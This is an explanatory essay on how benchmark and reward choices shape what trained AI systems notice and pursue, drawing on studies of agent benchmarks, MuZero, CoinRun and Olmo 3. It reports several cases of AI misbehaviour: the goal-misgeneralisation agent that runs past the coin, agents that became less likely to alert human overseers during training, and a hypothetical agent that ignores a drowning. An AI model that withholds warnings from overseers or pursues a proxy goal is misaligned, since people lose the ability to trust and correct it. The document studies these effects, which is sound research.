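The best evidence on whether developers' choices match the distribution of human work comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which they test and compare systems. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and compared them with 1,016 US occupations from O\*NET, a government database that describes what people in each job do. The researchers sampled tasks from many of the benchmarks, which left 10,288 tasks, and used a language model to assign each one to the relevant kinds of work and skills.

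Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, mainly programming, dominate the benchmarks, though these occupations make up only 7.6% of employment. Physical jobs are hard to test on a computer, so the researchers estimated how much of each area's work is digital. Management work is 88% digital but accounts for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. For legal work the figures are 70% and 0.3%, and for architecture and engineering they are 71% and 0.7%.

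The pattern was similar for skills. A disproportionate share of the tasks involved getting information or working with computers, although these skills account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight each job by how much it relies on the skill. Very few tasks involved skills for interacting with other people, even though most jobs need them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" drives the choice of benchmark tasks more than employment or economic value does. Benchmark builders favour work that they can describe in a short instruction and mark easily. The researchers estimated the economic value of each area by multiplying salaries by the number of people employed. Few benchmarks covered management, although it stood out as valuable and largely digital. Personal care, where wages are low, was neglected too.

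This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues inferred it from the pattern and did not ask the builders why they chose their tasks. Another possibility is that AI researchers, who program every day, build tests for the work they know. They may also expect progress in programming to help with other kinds of work, a possibility that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The figures are also limited to jobs in one country, and could look different for another economy. A language model sorted the tasks, and people who checked a sample agreed with it about nine times out of ten, but some tasks fit more than one category. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work or as computing. If the model tended to classify such tasks as computing, the figures would exaggerate the imbalance. The researchers also limited the number of tasks they took from large benchmarks,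 so the shares do not measure how much money or effort went into each area.

The most serious limitation of premise 2 is that benchmarks are not training sets. Wang and colleagues say benchmarks shape what developers train agents on, which is reasonable because companies compete on the scores. The Mellum 2 mix leans a similar way, with code and mathematics making up 45% of one version and 50% of the other. But the growth in office tasks that Barber and Denain describe suggests training may already be broader than the published benchmarks.

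### Choosing by market value

Builders could instead choose tasks by what the economy pays for. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they selected the five mainly digital occupations that contribute most to total wages. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. This gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

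The rule produced an unusually broad benchmark. The 220 tasks that OpenAI released touch 47.8% of the work areas and 58.5% of the skills in Wang and colleagues' scheme, and no other benchmark in their collection covers more. So even tests of digital work don't have to focus narrowly on programming.

The designers also did not require the answers to be easy to check. Experts compared the work of models and people without knowing which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader as well, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

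Wages and output are incomplete measures of how important work is, because they leave out unpaid work. A woman who gives up her job to look after her father earns no wage for it, and her care doesn't count towards GDP. If she and a neighbour paid each other to look after each other's fathers, the statistics would record two jobs, though the two men would need no more care than before. The Standard Occupational Classification also leaves out unpaid care, because it covers work that people do for pay or profit.

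Market value also depends on how much money people have. Poor patients with a dangerous disease may spend less on treatment than rich patients with a mild one. Cheap solutions have little market value too. The repeated scans and specialist appointments for the woman with scurvy contributed far more to economic output than the vitamin C that cured her.

GDPval also leaves out some work that people pay for. A sector that contributes 4% of GDP cannot qualify, however useful it is, and a small occupation in a large sector has little chance of being included. The first version also excludes manual work and tasks that involve a lot of unspoken know-how, personal information or communication between people. Its tasks come with full instructions, so it cannot measure salience between tasks, which here means working out what needs to be done. Its designers point out that people often have to do this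 in real jobs.

Still, market value is a better guide to importance than these gaps might suggest, because people do pay for things that matter to them, including food, medicine and legal advice. GDPval's rule is also public, so anyone can see what it excludes and propose a correction.

### Choosing by ease of checking

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only moments to check. Some claims are harder to check than to make. Anyone can say in a few seconds that a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for people, but it would take years to find out whether that is true.

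His "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. By verifiable he means that a task meets five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
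4. The mark closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The marks can rank solutions by quality, instead of only separating right from wrong.

The programmer Willison (2025) quotes a similar view from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says the best predictor of whether this kind of AI can learn a task is whether the results can be checked. Karpathy adds that the AI must be able to start again after a failed attempt. This is possible with a coding exercise but not with the treatment of a real patient.

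Wei supports the law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because he also observes that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions is unlikely to become popular. If hard-to-check work rarely becomes a benchmark, a list of solved benchmarks cannot show how AI would have done on such work. "Proportional" is also loose, since he gives no unit for ease of training or for verifiability, but the law is hard to dispute as a rule of thumb about training effort.

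Training Mellum 2 required far more marking than GDPval did. In each step of reinforcement learning, the Mellum 2 developers collected 16 attempts at each of 256 prompts, so 4,096 attempts needed marks. The direct version went through 500 steps, for about two million attempts. If an expert took an hour to mark each attempt, a single step would require about two years of full-time work. A laboratory can pay experts to mark a test of a few hundred tasks, but not to mark training attempts on this scale. The need for easy checking therefore probably restricts training more than it restricts the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied.

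In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) help separate ease of training from market value. They had a language model rate 17,951 tasks from O\*NET. The 43.9% of tasks that needed a body scored zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how reliably the result could be checked and how easily the setting could be simulated. The researchers averaged these ratings, rescaled them to 0–100 and combined them into a score for each occupation.

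Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average score, 56.1, while chief executives, whose results are subjective and whose surroundings are hard to simulate, scored low. Both findings fit the convenience explanation. Data entry clerks had the highest score of any single occupation, and pay had no clear relationship with the score once the researchers took seniority into account, so training on whatever is easiest would not automatically favour the best-paid work.

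But office and administrative work averaged 53.2, and business and financial work 50.4. If ease alone explained their choices, benchmark builders should have given these areas almost as much attention as programming. Something else must have favoured code, perhaps the builders' own experience or the size of the market for coding assistants. The comparison is rough because the scores are a language model's estimates, not results from training runs. Two other models produced very similar rankings, but that agreement does not prove the rankings right. The ratings are also based on recent training methods, while many of the benchmarks are several years old.

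### Is ease of checking inherited too?

Much of what makes a task easy to check is earlier human work, so ease of checking is not a neutral property of the task. Wei explains that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work beforehand. A competition problem is quick to mark only because somebody has already solved it and written down the answer. Code is quick to check if a programmer has written good tests. People built examinations to select students, and they wrote software tests because failures were expensive. Developers looking for tasks that a machine can mark find many of them in areas where people once cared enough to build a way of marking.

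On this account, choosing tasks because they are easy to check passes on human priorities indirectly, and those priorities are often old. In DeepSeek's use of GitHub, for example, the star threshold selects for projects that programmers like, and the requirement that a machine can verify the result favours software that already runs reliably and has good tests. Projects that nobody maintained are less likely to pass either filter, even if they addressed serious problems.

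This cannot be the full explanation, because some tasks are easy to check for reasons unrelated to anyone's concerns. Wei mentions finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. Hardly anyone needs the answer, but a computer can measure a proposed arrangement immediately. The rules of Sudoku also make every solution easy to check.

Caring about something does not make it easy to check, either. People have worried about how to bring up children and govern fairly for thousands of years, but they still have no standard tests for whether they have done so well. They disagree about what counts as success, the results take decades to appear, and nobody can restart a childhood. These obstacles correspond to Wei's first two conditions and Karpathy's requirement of a fresh start, and caring more would not remove all of them.

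How easy a task is to check depends on the structure of the problem and on people's past efforts to measure it, and the share of each differs between fields. Formal mathematics has a structure that suits checking, but people also had to build the programs that check proofs. Where the structure allows it, enough demand can make a task checkable. Office software, for example, had no automatic marking for most of its existence, but companies are now paying for replicas of it because they expect to make money from the result.

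Premise 2 therefore needs a correction. The evidence supports fairly well its claim that tasks are not chosen by how much a problem matters, since none of the filters or selection rules described here measure that. But its claim that the choice reflects what people want is too simple. Builders choose tasks that buyers will pay for and that can be marked cheaply, so few benchmarks cover management and legal work, even though companies and their customers value both highly.

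Better automatic graders should help with problems that people already recognise but whose answers are hard to check, such as judging a legal argument. They will help much less with problems that nobody has noticed, because nobody will think to commission tasks about them.

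## How could a choice of tasks shape what a trained system notices?

People leave most problems off the list of training tasks, often for reasons that have little to do with how serious the problems are. Premise 3 is that these choices affect what the trained system notices and pursues. One reason to expect this is that a system trained to raise a score has no need to keep track of anything that never affects the score. Researchers can use mathematics to work out exactly what such a system could ignore without lowering its score, but they need experiments to find out what it does ignore.

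### Forty states in a barn

A hypothetical robot works in a barn with a corridor ten positions long. It can step left or right, pull a lever at position 1, or give medicine to an animal that lives beside position 5. The lever is on or off, and the animal is well or ill, so the barn has 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states. At each step, a well animal has a 1% chance of falling ill, and an ill one recovers only if the robot gives it medicine. The robot earns a point for every step it spends at position 10 while the lever is on.

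To find out which states the robot can safely treat as the same, researchers use a relation called *bisimulation*. According to *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Givan, Dean and Greig extended it to systems with rewards in 2003 in order to make large problems smaller. A bisimulation sorts the states into classes. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, any two states s and s′ in the same class must meet two conditions for every action a:

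r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a), where each sum runs over the states u in one class, and the equation holds for every class

In words, each action must earn the same reward in both states, and must also give the same chance of reaching each class.

Suppose the robot is at position 3 with the lever on, and the animal is either well or ill. No action earns anything in either state, so the first condition holds. If the robot steps right, it reaches position 4 in both cases. A well animal has a 1% chance of falling ill during that step, while an ill one stays ill. If the classes leave out the animal's health, these outcomes all fall in the same class, so the robot has a 100% chance of reaching that class from either state. The same check works for every position and lever setting, so 20 classes are enough.

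Now suppose the robot also loses a point for every step the animal spends ill. At position 3, every action earns 0 if the animal is well and −1 if it is ill, so the first condition fails and the robot now has to distinguish all 40 states.

The animal's health can also matter when it is not part of the reward. If the animal lies down across the corridor whenever it is ill, the robot cannot get past until it gives the animal the medicine. The second condition then fails, because stepping right leads to different places depending on the animal's health. This limits how much premise 3 can explain, since a system can learn about a problem its builders never thought of if the problem interferes with something they reward. The watering program could learn about aphids this way if it had a camera.

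Bisimulation is stricter than a good policy requires. Once the robot has passed the sleeping-place with the lever on, it should keep going right whatever happens to the animal, but the two states are still not equivalent, because going left would lead to different results. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that the relation is also very sensitive to small numbers. If an ill animal reduced the reward by only 0.001 points per step, the robot would again need all 40 states. But with a discount factor of 0.99, standing at position 10 forever earns 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, and the illness could lower that total by at most 0.1. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states, which would count these two as close. For the same reason, a problem that makes up a tiny share of training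 may be relevant to the score but hardly affect what the system learns.

### Models that are accurate only where it matters

A robot that plans ahead needs a *model*, meaning a way to predict rewards and next states. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that a learner with limited capacity should model only what it needs to get the right results in the calculations it will use the model for, rather than try to predict everything.

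The calculation they have in mind is the Bellman update. Let v be a function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of future reward. For a policy π, the update is

T[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action the policy takes in state s, S′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

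Suppose an inaccurate model of the barn always predicts that the animal will be well. If every function in the set depends only on the robot's position and the lever, this model gives exactly the same updates as an accurate one. The barn has 40 × 4 = 160 combinations of state and action, and for each of them a value-equivalent model could give any probability that the animal will be ill next. If we add a function worth 5 when the animal is well and 0 when it is ill, the inaccurate model is no longer equivalent to an accurate one. When the animal is well, the inaccurate model gives an expected value of 5 for the next step, while an accurate model gives 0.99 × 5 = 4.95.

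Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it, and that with enough of them only a perfect model remains. They also prove that a new function has no effect if it is a weighted sum of functions already included. The number of training tasks is therefore a poor guide to their effect. If the rewards for a thousand errands in the barn depended only on the robot's position and the lever, the robot would not need a model of the animal until it was given a task that depended on the animal's health.

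In the researchers' experiments, value-equivalent models outperformed models trained to predict every transition, especially when the models had little capacity. A large network probably gains less from leaving things out. The theory also does not require a learner to discard what it does not need. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the principle only as letting a model leave out whatever has no bearing on the task.

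### What MuZero's model contains

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, is a real system that can be compared with this theory. AlphaZero planned using game rules supplied by its makers. MuZero learns its own model, which is trained to predict rewards, values and MuZero's own moves, but not what the board or screen will look like. The model turns each observation into a *hidden state*, a set of numbers, and predicts how that state will change.

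*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examined these hidden states in Mountain Car, a small control problem, and found that MuZero had learned essential parts of the dynamics from the reward signal alone. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied more complicated games by adding a decoder, a network for redrawing the observation from the hidden state. In Go and Gomoku, the decoder placed the stones accurately in positions like those from late in training. In three Atari games, it got the outlines mostly right but blurred or missed small moving objects. It could not redraw the ball in *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

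MuZero may still use a detail that the decoder misses. The decoder missed the ball in *Breakout*, where nothing matters more, but the agent still scored about 359 points on average, compared with 383 for a version without the decoder, so it was probably tracking the ball. The decoder may have missed it because a ball covers very few pixels. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) note in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* that a decoder trained on the average error over all pixels can achieve a low error by mainly reproducing the easy parts of the picture.

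Guei and colleagues also let the decoder influence MuZero's training, so training favored hidden states that included visual detail. Anand and colleagues trained a decoder that could read the hidden states but not change them. In the game *Chaser*, ordinary MuZero kept precise information about the player's character in the current frame but lost it when predicting five steps ahead. When the researchers made redrawing the picture part of MuZero's training, its predictions kept the character's position, and its average score on unseen levels of 16 games rose from 0.50 to 0.57 out of a maximum of 1. The reward had not reliably trained MuZero to keep even the information that would have helped it with the task.

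He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, reached a similar conclusion by testing how well MuZero's learned model predicts reward. The predictions were accurate for a step or two but got worse further ahead, even for MuZero's own way of playing. They were also less accurate for sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In *Lunar Lander* and *Breakout*, planning with the learned model failed completely when the search no longer favoured MuZero's usual moves. What a system learns therefore depends on the situations it has been in as well as on what earns a reward, so a robot that always hurries past the animal collects little data about how medicine works.

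Anand and colleagues tested more directly what happens when the reward changes. They trained MuZero on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm and then gave it tasks with new reward functions in the same kind of setting. It succeeded 97.6% of the time on the training tasks but only 26.5% on the new ones. The researchers suggest that its model may "over-represent features that are important to the training tasks", which is very close to premise 3.

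Other results make this explanation less certain. Training the model to redraw the whole picture should have protected features that the original tasks neglected, but the success rate on new tasks was no better, at 25.0%. MuZero also had to work out what the new reward was, which can be difficult even with a perfect model of the arm. After further training on the new tasks, it succeeded 94.1% of the time. Its initial failure is weak evidence that it lacked the information it needed.

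### The coin at the end of the level

Sometimes a system learns to pursue a different goal from the one its builders wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay competent in a new environment but seem to follow a different goal from the one in their training reward. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, to distinguish it from an ordinary failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

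Their best-known experiment uses *CoinRun*, a simple video game. The player starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generated a wide variety of training levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

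In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which of the two was the goal. Nobody had decided that the right-hand side was important. This complicates the argument that systems inherit human priorities, because the agent picked up a feature of the environment that people had chosen but not a priority that they held. Systems can also inherit accidents of design, and the resulting behavior can look the same as behavior based on human priorities until conditions change.

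How often the agent reaches the coin can be misleading, because it may hit the coin by accident while moving right. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from the standard agent's better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The standard agent did not seek out the coin and kept going past it.

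When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere in the level. These results support premise 3, because they show that changing the task distribution changed what the agent pursued. They also suggest that the problem is fairly easy to fix once somebody notices the regularity in the coin's position and sees that it is worth breaking.

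The learner's design also affects which regularity it learns. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training levels had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method.

In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra keys.

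### From game agents to language models

All of these agents learned from scratch in a narrow environment, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text when reinforcement learning begins. Its base model has information about animals, illness and medicine, and training it on tasks about levers gives it no direct reward for losing that information. The 20 classes in the barn show what an ideal robot could ignore, so we can't use them to predict what a language model would forget. Training might still change how often the model mentions the animal, as a side effect of changes that help with the levers.

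Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, provide some evidence about side effects of this kind. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose makers released versions from several stages of training. All of the versions in the study started from the same base model, and they fall into three groups:

- *Think* models first imitated about 2.3 million worked examples from two other AI models, then learned to prefer better answers over worse ones, and finally went through reinforcement learning.
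- *Instruct* models had the same kinds of training with examples from a wider range of sources.
- *RL-Zero* models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with separate versions for mathematics, code, following instructions and a general mix.

The RL-Zero models are the most useful for testing premise 3, since they show what reinforcement learning does without the additional imitation. The researchers had each model answer every prompt 16 times and used another network to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measured diversity as

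D = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of answers)

A score of 0 means that all 16 answers have the same meaning, and a score near 1 means they are very different. The table gives the scores for writing stories, summarising news and responding to open-ended requests.

| Model | Stories | News summaries | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 0.279 | 0.319 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.543 | 0.201 | 0.309 |
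| RL-Zero, code | 0.533 | 0.193 | 0.178 |
| RL-Zero, instructions | 0.546 | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| RL-Zero, general mix | 0.523 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| Think, final version | 0.199 | 0.091 | 0.146 |
| Instruct, final version | 0.202 | 0.072 | 0.113 |

Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed the diversity of the stories and did not make them better. An AI judge comparing stories from the RL-Zero models with stories from the base model preferred each about half the time. Karouzos and colleagues connect this to the lack of a reward for creative writing. The Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of such comparisons, but their stories were much more alike.

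The effects of training on one kind of task can spread to others, and it is hard to predict where they will appear. The stories alone would suggest that a domain without rewards stays as it was, but all the RL-Zero models, including the one trained on mathematics, produced news summaries that were 25% to 34% less varied than the base model's. The version trained on code also gave much more uniform responses to open-ended requests. More training does not necessarily make these effects worse. A later version trained on code for more steps scored 0.314 on open-ended requests, almost as high as the base model.

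Losing diversity can be an improvement if the lost answers were wrong. To check for this, the researchers compared only the correct answers on tasks with verifiable answers. About 83% of the loss in diversity remained on a set of instruction-following tasks, but less than 10% remained on one set of coding tasks.

Averaged over all 15 tasks in the study, the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity. In the Think models, the first stage of imitation removed 62% of that diversity, and the final stage of reinforcement learning restored 4 percentage points. Across these models, imitating text narrowed the answers far more than learning from rewards did. But other AI models had written most of that text, and one of the two teachers for the Think models, DeepSeek-R1, had itself gone through reinforcement learning. So a developer's choice of tasks for one model can affect another model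 that imitates its text.

Diversity is also only a rough sign of salience, because it measures how much the answers to one prompt differ, not what they are about. A model could replace all its stories about families with stories about engineers and keep the same diversity score. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their measures which perspectives a model has lost.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

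According to one influential view, RLVR mostly changes how often a language model produces answers that it could already produce. If this is right, human text has more influence than the choice of tasks, because training on checkable tasks could only reinforce approaches that the base model had already learned from that text.

Researchers can test this by letting a model try a problem many times. If it has a probability p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

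1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and is almost certain to do so in 256. If training raises the success rate to 50%, the trained model does far better on a single attempt, but its advantage disappears after enough attempts. The base model can even overtake it if training concentrates on one popular method and abandons a rare method that some problems require, because the trained model then has no chance of solving those problems, however many attempts it gets. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that base models did outperform models trained with RLVR when both had many attempts.

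The Olmo models give some further support to this view. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, every model solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. On a single attempt, the base model solved 56% and the Think model 93%. Training seems to have made the model more reliable but given it few new abilities. This is a weak test because the base model already solved nearly every problem within 16 attempts, which left almost no room for a new ability to show up. The RL-Zero models scored only 50% to 61% on a single attempt, so reinforcement learning without the earlier imitation did little to improve even reliability.

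The way RLVR works makes the re-weighting view plausible. Since a model learns nothing from tasks that it always fails, training can only strengthen what it already does occasionally. But small changes in frequency can add up to abilities that look new. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a thousand attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. AlphaGo Zero also learned by making some moves more likely than others, and it gained a skill at Go that it lacked when it began with random moves.

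Even if the re-weighting view is correct, it counts less against premise 3 than it first appears to. An idea is salient to a model when it comes up without prompting, so training that makes an idea come up more or less often changes its salience, even if the model gains no ability. Suppose a medical model considers a patient's diet in one out of 50 attempts at a diagnosis. If its training cases include scurvy, that one attempt could earn a high reward, and the model might soon ask about diet most of the time. If diet never explains any of the cases, the habit could fade, though the model could still explain scurvy if asked. On this view, text largely determines which ideas a model has available, and the choice of tasks affects which of them it uses.

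### Ability and unprompted attention

None of this evidence measures salience between tasks, because every test of the Olmo models began with a prompt that told the model what to do. The comparison suggested for the watering program, with and without the problem pointed out, would suit language models too. A researcher could, for example, ask a model to tidy a hospital's spreadsheet in which several patients show signs of scurvy, count how often it mentions them, and then ask about them directly. Doing this before and after RLVR would separate the two kinds of change:

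| Hypothetical result | Mentions the problem unasked | Recognises it when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 80% |
| After training, lower salience | 10% | 80% |
| After training, higher ability | 30% | 95% |

Zarov and colleagues came close to this when they found that their agents became less likely to alert human overseers as training went on. But an agent may also stay silent because it did not understand what was happening, or because it recognised the danger and continued with its task anyway. To attribute the silence to salience, researchers would have to show that the agent could identify the danger when asked and would raise the alarm once someone pointed it out.

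## Do rewards taken from the world or from curiosity avoid human choice?

Every reward described so far depends on a person who decided in advance what counts as success, by writing the rules of a game, an answer key or a set of tests. Researchers have proposed two kinds of reward meant to do without that person. A *grounded reward* comes from measured consequences in the world, such as a patient's pulse or the weight of a harvest. An *intrinsic reward* comes from the learner's own state, such as how far an observation differed from its prediction. Either might be a counterexample to premise 1, unlike games and checkable exercises.

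### The trouble with judging actions in advance

The best-known argument for grounded rewards is Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. They object to human *prejudgement*, their term for having an expert score a model's proposed treatment, lesson or experiment before anyone has tried it. If experts underrate a good idea, training pushes the model away from it. Silver and Sutton conclude that relying on prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

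Suppose one of the seven specialists who saw the woman with scurvy had scored an assistant's advice. Advice to order another scan would probably have scored higher than advice to eat oranges, since the specialists themselves ordered scans. A program that could try both on many similar patients, and measure how far each patient could walk a week later, would soon learn to recommend oranges.

Expert ratings limit a system to what experts can recognise as good, which often goes well beyond what they could have thought of themselves. A specialist who would never have suggested oranges might see the point on reading the suggestion. But experts can also fail to recognise a good idea. Some grandmasters distrusted AlphaZero's moves, and would presumably have marked them down if they had been raters.

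Human opinion can still be a grounded reward if it measures a consequence, as when a person eats a cake and says whether it was tasty. An expert who scores the recipe without tasting the cake is prejudging it.

Silver and Sutton also expect experience to correct inherited mistakes. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver similarly imagines a language model in a society that thinks the world is flat. Without contact with the world, the model would keep repeating the error. This argument addresses whether an agent's beliefs are correct, but not which subjects it pays attention to. If an agent's only reward were the barley harvest in one valley, it could learn from experience for centuries without the shape of the Earth ever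 affecting its reward.

### Signals that people already measure

Silver and Sutton write that the world "abounds" with quantities that could serve as rewards, and they name 23 of them. Profit, sales and income come from business, exam results from schools, likes from social media and health metrics from medicine. Only power, distance, speed and energy consumption are physical quantities, and someone still has to decide whose speed or which building's energy use to record. Hunger and pain exist whether or not an institution measures them, but an agent needs a sensor or a report to detect them.

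People began to measure most of these quantities because they cared about them. Silver and Sutton suggest carbon dioxide levels as a reward for an agent working on global warming. The gas was accumulating in the atmosphere long before Charles Keeling began measuring it continuously on Mauna Loa in 1958, but an agent built in 1950 would have had no such record to learn from.

The essay partly answers this worry by adding that events and raw observations supply innumerable further signals. A street camera produces millions of numbers that nobody has ever named. But choosing among them requires a standard, and Silver and Sutton propose to let the user supply it. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and return a single number, which one can write as

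r = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ; u)

Here the x's are measured signals and u is what the user has asked for and said so far. If the user wants to learn Spanish, g could return the user's Spanish exam results. So Silver and Sutton want to keep the agent's aim under a person's control, but stop people from judging in advance how the agent pursues it.

### A health agent, worked through

Another of their examples is a user who wants to get fitter, for whom the reward would depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. They give no formula, so here is an invented one for each day:

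r = steps / 10,000 + hours of sleep / 8 − resting heart rate / 60

A day with 8,000 steps, seven hours of sleep and a resting pulse of 66 gets a reward of 0.8 + 0.875 − 1.1 = 0.575. If the agent's advice leads the user to reach 10,000 steps and a pulse of 63, the reward rises to 0.825, whether or not a doctor would have approved of the advice.

Silver and Sutton imagine a health agent that also monitors diet. If a user living on crackers developed scurvy, they would grow weaker and take fewer steps, which would lower the agent's reward. The agent could handle this very well, since it could discover that fruit restores the lost reward even if nobody had mentioned scurvy. Scurvy affects the reward here much as the ill animal did when it blocked the robot's corridor.

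Other problems leave the reward unchanged. A user can slowly lose her hearing and still walk and sleep as well as before. Her treadmill may keep a neighbour awake, but only her own sleep counts. Some changes also move the reward for the wrong reason. Pregnancy raises the resting heart rate, so it would count as a decline in health. A beta blocker, a common heart drug, would improve the reward even for a user who didn't need it.

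A mole that is turning into skin cancer is a harder case, because it could eventually affect sleep, steps and everything else. How much that counts today depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a point lost in five years is worth about a hundred-millionth of a point now, so the agent has practically no reason to mention the mole. With a factor of 0.999, the same point is worth 0.16 now, and an agent with a camera might learn to send the user to a doctor, though it would probably need records from many users over many years.

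Silver and Sutton would let users correct the reward along the way by saying how satisfied they are. This feedback helps mainly when the user already knows that something is wrong. A pregnant user would soon complain about an agent that kept trying to lower her pulse. But the user who is losing her hearing may not have noticed, and her neighbour has no way to complain to the agent.

### A small input and a rich world

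Silver and Sutton would probably reply that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of autonomous learning. For example, AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more. But the volume of human data is a poor measure of its influence on priorities. The rules of Go fit on a page, and they determined what AlphaGo Zero could learn about. Similarly, the three-word request "improve my fitness" determines whether the agent works on fitness or Spanish.

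They could also point out that even a very simple reward may demand wide competence. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes an imagined agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, the agent might have to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. On this view, the narrowness of a reward matters less than it seems, because earning it in a complex world requires the agent to learn many other things.

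Alexander's published reply, *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, quotes the passage that limits this claim, which is that an agent must ultimately acquire any abilities "repeatedly demanded by its environment". If deafness never affects the reward, the environment doesn't demand the ability to notice it. The claim is also about what an agent can do, not what stands out to it. The pebble collector might understand tides and swimmers well and still never report a drowning, because the report would bring in no pebbles.

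Alexander himself objects that Silver, Singh and colleagues seem to generalize from six abilities, including perception, language and imitation, to all of human intelligence. He asks about a seventh, the ability to design reinforcement learning agents. Reward could apparently produce this ability only in an environment that rewards such designs, and he leaves open whether people's reasons for designing agents could be expressed as a reward. Designing an agent usually includes choosing its reward, so a machine with this ability could take over that choice. But the machine would need a score for its designs, and somebody would have to choose that score.

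In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues (2022) object to combining all rewards into one number. An agent that keeps several rewards separate can adjust when priorities change, while one that uses a fixed sum is committed to one set of trade-offs. The invented health formula, for example, counts 1,250 extra steps as equal to an extra hour of sleep.

### What Silver and Sutton have done since

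At a forum in Heidelberg in September 2025, Silver accepted that some parts of the world are bad places to learn by trial and error. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports an example from the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad. An agent could in principle learn to control the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider, but a mistake could send protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver recommended learning by trial and error in areas where mistakes are small. Relying on grounded rewards therefore steers work towards areas where mistakes do little harm and results arrive quickly, much as relying on verifiers steers it towards answers that are easy to check.

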